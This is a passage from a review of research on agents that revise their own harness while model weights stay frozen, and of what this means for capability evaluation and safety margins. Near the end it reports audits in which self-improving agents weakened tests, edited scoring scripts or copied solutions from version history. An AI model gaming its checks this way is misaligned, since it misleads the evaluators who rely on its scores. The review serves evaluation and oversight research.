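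Experiments support the claims that a harness can make a fixed model more reliable and, for repetitive work, let it replace a larger model. The case for a broad gain in capability is much weaker. Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His examples include tools and scaffolding, but also training on human feedback, which changes the weights. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 estimates, expressed as multiples of training compute, apply to particular benchmarks, and the largest involve fine-tuning. The RRSI search, which was designed to find edits that generalise, made a useful but modest gain of about 4 points on three professional benchmarks it had not used.

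Davidson and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from their estimates. They argued that developers should leave a safety margin when judging how dangerous a model could become, because people can keep improving it after its release. A large improvement on one dangerous task would be enough to justify that margin, even without broad gains.

### Systems that revise their own harness

The best-known attempt at continued self-improvement is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents that run on frozen models. In each round, an agent from the archive rewrites its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Successful versions join the archive, and later rounds can build on any of them. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another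 programming benchmark.

These gains could compound because revising an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at fixing software should also get better at fixing itself. However, the hand-written procedure that turns test results into instructions for improvement stays fixed, because the agent can't edit it. The compounding also depends on the task. Jenny Zhang and colleagues point out that getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

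Their newer system, a "hyperagent", combines the part that solves tasks and the part that writes revisions in one program, and the agent can edit all of it. On Polyglot it gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although it was not designed for programming. It also improved on held-out tasks in reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. Its revisions added a persistent memory and a way to track how well they worked.

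One test moved a hyperagent from paper reviews and robotics to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It was still good at producing improved agents there, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that writes revisions. This is direct evidence that a system can improve its own method of improvement while the model's weights stay frozen. But the starting agent was very weak, since it answered each task with a single model call. The system also could not change how it scored agents or, in the main experiments, how it chose which one to revise. The researchers say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

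A different group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, asked whether a model can improve its harness without help from a stronger one. Each round has four steps:

1. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause.
2. The same model reads a summary of these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause.
3. The system tests every edit on the original tasks and on a second set, whose records the model never sees. It accepts an edit if the score rises on at least one set and falls on neither.
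4. The system merges the accepted edits into the harness for the next round.

The starting harness had only a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. The table shows the success rate over both sets of tasks, before and after.

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (64 tasks) | 42.2% → 53.9% | 18.0% → 36.7% | 46.1% → 57.0% |
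| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 46.0% → 52.5% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 52.0% → 55.5% |
| AppWorld (180 tasks) | 48.6% → 58.9% | 22.5% → 52.2% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

A few edits were enough. On Terminal-Bench, the final harness for MiniMax M2.5 keeps only three: an instruction to create the required output file early, an instruction to use the correct format for images, and a reminder after 50 tool messages to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step. On AppWorld, GLM-5 could evidently do the work already, but it had been reading only the first page of long lists and giving written answers to tasks that asked only for an action. Instructions to read every page and to leave the answer blank on action-only tasks account for much of the largest gain in the table.

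Some of the smaller gains may be luck. The study uses the second set of tasks to help choose which edits to keep, so it is not an untouched test. If an edit has no real effect, and chance is equally likely to move each score up or down, the edit will pass on both sets a quarter of the time. On the second set of SWE-bench tasks, GLM-5 rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts. The study also compares each final harness only with the starting one, not with repeated attempts at the same total cost.

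*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the search use much less compute. It gives each task its own harness, a text that divides the task among several agents and specifies what information they pass to one another. After each attempt, a language model judges whether the new result is better than the previous one, and another model call uses the history of these verdicts to revise the text. Each round therefore needs only one new attempt and one comparison.

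They tested this on 30 invented machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After two revisions of the harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort beat the same model at maximum effort on 20 of the 30. The final run cost 7% less than the run at maximum effort, not counting the two earlier attempts at the task, but 2.4 times as much as a run at high effort without the harness. Language models judged the final results by the same criteria that had guided the revisions, so the harnesses may be partly tuned to the judges' preferences.

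Sonnet's gains levelled off after two to four revisions, and it did not consistently catch up with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model. The harness text also changed little after the first revision. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the first revision scored 0.82 against the original, while later revisions scored 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, each against the version before it. Hyunin Lee and colleagues conclude that their method complements stronger models but does not replace them.

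All four systems keep the model's weights frozen, but they differ in what else stays fixed.

| System | What writes the edits | What the search cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent itself | The procedure that tells the agent what to improve; the scoring |
| Hyperagents | The agent itself | The scoring; in the main experiments, the choice of which agent to revise |
| Self-Harness | The model that does the tasks | The grouping of failures; the rule for accepting edits; the scoring |
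| Recursive Harness Self-Improvement | A separate model call | The instructions for writing revisions; the judging criteria |

### Does a fixed proposer hold the search back?

If the proposer never improves, it may limit further gains. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that most self-improving agents depend on fixed loops designed by people, and that these loops scale poorly as the agents become more capable. Adding a second system to improve the proposer leaves the same problem, because that system is then fixed. Hyperagents avoid this problem by letting the proposer edit itself. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents in everyday use, in which lessons from each task improve both the harness and the system that revises it, even though there are no correct answers to learn from.

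However, a stronger model in the proposer's role may add little. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as proposers for the same three task-solving models. The proposers could edit written skills (reusable instructions for a type of task) and, on one benchmark, also prompts and memories. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can apply such skills, the smallest proposer, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a 3.8-point gain, compared with 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

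These differences look small partly because the gains are small. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the worst proposer gained only 0.6 points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points would mean the best one gained several times as much. The ranking is also unreliable. If SkillsBench used 86 tasks, which is consistent with its percentages, the small model's lead over Opus 4.6 is about four solved tasks across three agents. Shah and Kathrotia interpret this study as showing that proposers are about equally good only above a minimum level of competence. They suggest a threshold of roughly 32 billion parameters, although the 9-billion-parameter model did well in this study.

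The choice of task-solving model mattered far more. The weakest of the three task-solving models, even with its best proposer, scored 19 to 35 points below the strongest with its worst proposer. The next table shows six models' success rates with the original harness and after revisions by whichever of three proposers helped that model most. Picking the best of three slightly overstates the gains.

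| Model doing the tasks | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% | 3.6% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% | 25.0% → 29.3% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% | 28.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% | 42.4% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% | 54.0% → 57.2% | 24.4% → 27.9% |
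| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% | 61.0% → 64.6% | 25.6% → 31.4% |

Models of middling ability gained the most on SWE-bench and MCP-Atlas. Minhua Lin and colleagues attribute the strong models' smaller gains to a lack of room for improvement. That can't fully explain the difference, because Opus 4.6 also fixed a smaller share of its failures on SWE-bench (10%, against 24% for Qwen3-235B). A strong model's remaining failures are probably harder to fix. The pattern didn't hold on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus 4.6.

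The weaker models often failed to use what the proposer had written. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. Qwen3-32B also soon stopped following the skills it did load. A language model rated how closely each run followed the loaded skill, and its average rating for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while the average for Opus 4.6 fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. A proposer can't fix this by writing better instructions, though code that enforces a step might help.

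This study varied the model behind the proposer but kept the procedure the same, and the procedure may matter more. When Park and colleagues removed the list of edit types and the schedule for trying them, their search did worse with the same models. The hyperagent that was moved to mathematics grading also benefited mainly from a better procedure. However, Yang and colleagues got worse harnesses from a cheaper proposer. Their search covered tools and code as well as instructions, which may demand more of the model.

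A better proposer can speed up a search without raising its limit. Suppose the changes within a proposer's reach could fix failures worth 30 points in total, and each round fixes 10% of those that remain. After ten rounds, the score has risen by 19.5 points. If the proposer instead improved each round, fixing 10%, 20%, 40% and then 80% of the remaining failures, the score would rise by 27 points in four rounds, but the gain could still never exceed 30. To go further, the proposer would have to find changes previously out of reach, such as a new tool.

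Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) similarly argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a system with frozen weights will eventually reach a ceiling, but that the range of tasks it can do can still grow before then if it rewrites its tools, its tests and the way it breaks tasks down. They also argue that adding more agents does not raise the ceiling, though a majority vote might help if the agents fail on different tasks. They propose an experiment to test the hypothesis but have not run it.

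### How far the comparison with learners holds

Several limits on tuning a learner also apply to harnesses: gains shrink as the starting point improves, the best score in a noisy search is partly luck, and a gain on one benchmark may disappear on another. These limits come from choosing among candidates by their test scores, so they apply whether the candidate is a learning rate or a program.

The analogy breaks down when it comes to what sets the ceiling. A tuned learner gets all of its knowledge from the same training data, and the same budget limits every candidate. A harness can bring in more from outside the model:

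- Tools and documents supply facts that the weights lack, as in the question about the producer of *Blow Out*.
- Program code can do steps that the model does badly, such as comparing symbols pixel by pixel in a game.
- A stronger proposer can write its own knowledge into the harness. In the household games, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that never called the small model.

Only the first two support the idea that better software can take the fixed model further. The third partly replaces the fixed model's work with another model's. Self-Harness is a cleaner test because the model gets no help from a stronger proposer, though it still learns from the benchmark result for each attempt. Its largest gains came from following a task's rules, reading all the available records and recovering from errors. None of these gives the model a new skill the way further training might.

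How long a harness can keep improving depends on how much new information the task supplies. When the agent can run experiments, search documents or test programs, each attempt may reveal something that the next version of the harness can use. No study so far has shown these gains continuing at a steady rate over a long period while the model's weights stay fixed.

### What evaluators can conclude from a score

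A test in one harness can badly understate what a model can do. Shah and Kathrotia started with a deliberately simple 142-line harness on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs. The harness allowed only 12 turns and never shortened the history. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 2 of 40 held-out tasks in it. An automated search, with a stronger Gemini model proposing changes, then added code that condensed old output, showed large files in sections, and kept the agent from finishing until its edits compiled and a test run succeeded. In the new harness, Flash solved 16 of the 40 tasks and used less than half as many tokens per task.

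Neither repeated attempts nor written advice could replace the code. With three attempts per task, the original harness still solved only two tasks, because its history overflowed the same way each time. Another search was limited to writing a file of rules. The first rule told the model not to finish without a tested edit, but the model often finished early anyway and solved only one task.

The harness found for Flash also helped the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, which solved only 4 of the 40 tasks in the original harness but 15 in the new one, with no further search. An evaluator who tested Argon only in the original harness would have missed most of its ability, and would have ranked it far below Flash running in the new one. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the choice of harness can also lead evaluators to underestimate a leading model on an official benchmark.

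This is the best evidence for a large safety margin. Searches can also be cheap (Yang and colleagues' budget was $20), so many people can run them after a model is released. A user with a harmful goal needs only one harness that works for that goal. If the user can tell from the result whether an attempt succeeded, as is usually possible when breaking into a computer system, they can also use that feedback to guide the search and keep trying. The number of tasks solved at least once therefore matters more than the success rate of a single attempt.

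The argument that a better harness adds little applies to models that evaluators have already tested in a good one. On the three benchmarks in the table above, Opus 4.6 gained between 2.6 and 5.8 points. Wang and colleagues found no average gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, and METR found that two commercial coding agents did no better than its own simple agents. Many of the edits that searches find, such as condensing a long history or checking the work before finishing, are ones a competent developer would include from the start.

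These cases are consistent, because the margin covers what the evaluators failed to find. The margin also varies greatly between tasks. With the same search method, GLM-5 gained 40.6 points on AppWorld and 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified. A margin measured on one task or model is therefore a poor guide to another, and a single multiple of training compute would be too large for some tasks and far too small for others.

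Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by running a search themselves. They could start from a strong general agent that has memory and can run code, give the search the same feedback a later user would have, and compare the result with repeated attempts on the same budget. The final score has to come from tasks not used in the search. The margin then needs to cover only what later searches might add, and should be larger if the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

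The scoring system also has to be out of the agent's reach. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests or edited scoring scripts they had permission to change. In other cases, agents copied the solution from the project's version history. Such a search would overstate the model's capability, whereas testing it in a poor harness would understate it.

A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that rules on AI self-improvement often cover only retraining, so an agent that rewrites its own tools would not trigger them. They recommend auditing changes to the harness as well. Evaluators would then know when an old score no longer describes the system in use.
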